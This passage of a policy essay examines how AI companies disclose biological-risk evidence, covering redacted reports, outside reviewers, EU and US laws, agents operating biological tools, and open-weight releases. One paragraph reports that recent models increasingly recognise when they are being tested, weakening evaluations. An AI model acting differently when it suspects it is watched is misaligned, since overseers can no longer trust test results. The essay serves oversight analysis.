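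Companies could make redacted reports easier to trust by giving a reason for each redaction. From a label such as "Removed because it describes a weakness in a safeguard", readers would learn that the redaction wasn't made to protect a trade secret, while an attacker would learn almost nothing.

#### Outside reviewers

A company can also show the complete text to a reviewer it trusts, who then publishes an opinion. In 2026 SecureBio reviewed the unredacted chemical and biological section of an Anthropic risk report. Such a reviewer can check whether the redacted passages support the public conclusion and whether the company removed anything merely because it was awkward.

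A reviewer who reads the full text sees the results the company chose to write down, but cannot tell whether a better test would have drawn more ability out of the model. The reviewer also cannot confirm that the safeguards were running everywhere. Someone could have read excellent test results for Anthropic's classifiers in 2025 without learning that the contractor platforms did not use them. To check these things, the reviewer would need to test the model and inspect the company's systems.

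SecureBio also has ties to the industry. It sells evaluations to the leading companies, helps build their safeguards and has received grants from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body. Few people without such ties would understand the evidence, so some dependence is hard to avoid, but that dependence gives a reviewer a reason to stay on good terms with the company. SecureBio also has contracts with the American government and is involved in one with the EU's AI Office, which makes it less dependent on the companies.

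Outside reviewers with private access sometimes disagree with the company in public. METR (2026) reviewed another section of Anthropic's February report, which covered the risk from AI automating research rather than biology. Anthropic shared additional non-public material with METR. The company had argued that the catastrophic risk was very low, but METR concluded that the report did not adequately support that claim.

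Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, has had the power to request an outside review and approve the reviewer. This is better than leaving the choice to managers, but such reviews don't yet routinely cover biology. Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of the chemical and biological evidence for Mythos 5.1, its previous model, even though outside groups had looked at other risks. Anthropic's own conclusion relied heavily on the opinions of a few experts, which a second group of experts could usefully check.

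Tests may also become less reliable as models learn to recognise them. Models sometimes express suspicion that they are being tested, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 did so more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes it harder to predict how they will behave in real use. A reviewer who reads only the test results would have the same difficulty.

### What the law requires

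The European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act turn some of these voluntary practices into duties. Companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
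|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 training calculations | Developers with a model above 10^26 calculations and yearly revenue over $500 million | Large developers, defined much as in California |
| Biological risk | One of the risks that companies must always assess | Expert-level help with a weapon that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people | Much the same as in California |
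| What the public sees | Summaries, where these are needed to assess or reduce the risk | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | A safety framework and related disclosures |
| What companies may withhold from the public | Details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information | Trade secrets and details that affect cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Similar categories |

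The EU code deals most directly with evidence that is dangerous to publish. A company gives its full safety framework and a detailed report on each model to the EU's AI Office, while the public gets at most a summary. Officials can then ask about details that would be unsafe to print, but this works only if the office has enough people who understand biology. The code also generally expects independent outside evaluators to test the model, with exceptions, such as when a company can't find a qualified one. The code doesn't help with a company that refuses to sign, as Meta did in 2025, unless officials use their powers under the AI Act itself.

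SB 53 relies more on publication. A large developer must publish its thresholds and summarise its assessment of catastrophic risk, including how far it used outside evaluators. If it redacts anything, it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the complete version for five years. But the state does not automatically receive that version, so in most cases nobody outside the company will compare it with the published one.

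California also requires a company to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours. These deadlines would matter most after an attack or a theft of model weights. It's less clear that either law would have forced Anthropic to reveal the gap in its contractor platforms, since no known harm resulted.

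SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that a model provides if people can already get it in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. A chatbot that repeats a textbook paragraph therefore adds no catastrophic risk under the law. The exclusion probably doesn't cover a plan that a chatbot makes for a particular user by combining 20 papers, because nobody could have found the plan in that form. A court might have to decide how similar the existing information must be for the exclusion to apply.

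None of these rules sets a level of biological danger above which a company may not release a model. They mostly require companies to set their own limits, explain them and follow them. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a framework that would make biological weapons a priority risk and have a government agency review at least once a year which developers the framework covers. Because Anthropic was proposing rules for itself, the framework's omissions deserve as much attention as its contents.

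### Agents that operate biological tools

Most of the safeguards described so far are designed for someone who asks a question and reads an answer. An AI agent can instead run software and act on the results. If the software includes a biological model, the agent can do much of the specialist computer work that was once a barrier for untrained people.

The Frontier Model Forum's July 2026 brief, *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, distinguishes two dangers. Agents could let more people use existing biological tools, because the agent chooses the tool, prepares the data and explains the output. They could also help experts design something more dangerous than they could before. The novice trials provide little evidence about the second danger.

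The evidence on current agents is mixed. Chan and colleagues describe ABC-Bench, a SecureBio test in which every agent beat the median expert at designing DNA fragments and programming laboratory robots. They also describe CRISPR-GPT, which helped junior researchers plan successful gene-editing experiments. But in a second SecureBio test, which is more like a real project, agents used protein-design tools effectively and still applied their knowledge inconsistently across the project's many steps.

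Agents make monitoring harder because no single step has to look dangerous. An agent might search a database, run a structure predictor and write a short program, all of which scientists routinely do. The Forum recommends that companies monitor the whole sequence of actions, including which tools the agent uses and what code it runs. For riskier work, it suggests extra authorisation, records of use and a human reviewer. It also warns that safeguards built into one biological tool are unlikely to be enough, so the company that runs the agent, the tool's developer and the DNA suppliers each need their own.

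The brief is a reasonable list of problems, but it is preliminary. It draws on conversations with experts, many of them at the Forum's member companies, and most of its claims are about what agents "may" do. It proposes no threshold at which an agent becomes too dangerous to connect to a tool, and it recommends coordination among many parties without giving any of them a firm duty.

### Developers who release open weights

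Almost all of a company's controls depend on keeping the model on the company's own computers. With open weights, the developer can't check requests, close accounts or send a doubtful question to a weaker model. If it finds a gap like the one in Anthropic's contractor platforms, it can fix only the next model.

An open-weight developer therefore has to do most of its safety work before release, by filtering the training data, testing the model and deciding whether to publish it. The tests should also cover what the model could do after someone modifies it. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained a version to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology, and concluded that this version still fell short of the company's High threshold.

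Open weights make it easier for outsiders to check safety claims, although a closed model is easier to control. Any qualified scientist can test an open model without asking permission, signing an agreement or relying on the company's account, and can publish a critical result.

The laws treat open and closed models fairly similarly. California's SB 53 applies to large developers whether or not they release the weights, and the EU does not exempt open models that pose systemic risk. But a developer with less than $500 million in revenue is exempt from SB 53's main duties, even if its open model is as capable as a larger company's closed one.

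The Forum thinks open-weight models increase the risks from agents, because people could modify the models or connect them to other tools. Several of its members sell access to closed models, so they have a commercial interest in that conclusion. The concern is still sound, because a developer can test a model only with the tools that exist at the time. If someone later builds a much better biological model, users could connect it to the old open-weight model, and the developer's assessment would no longer apply.
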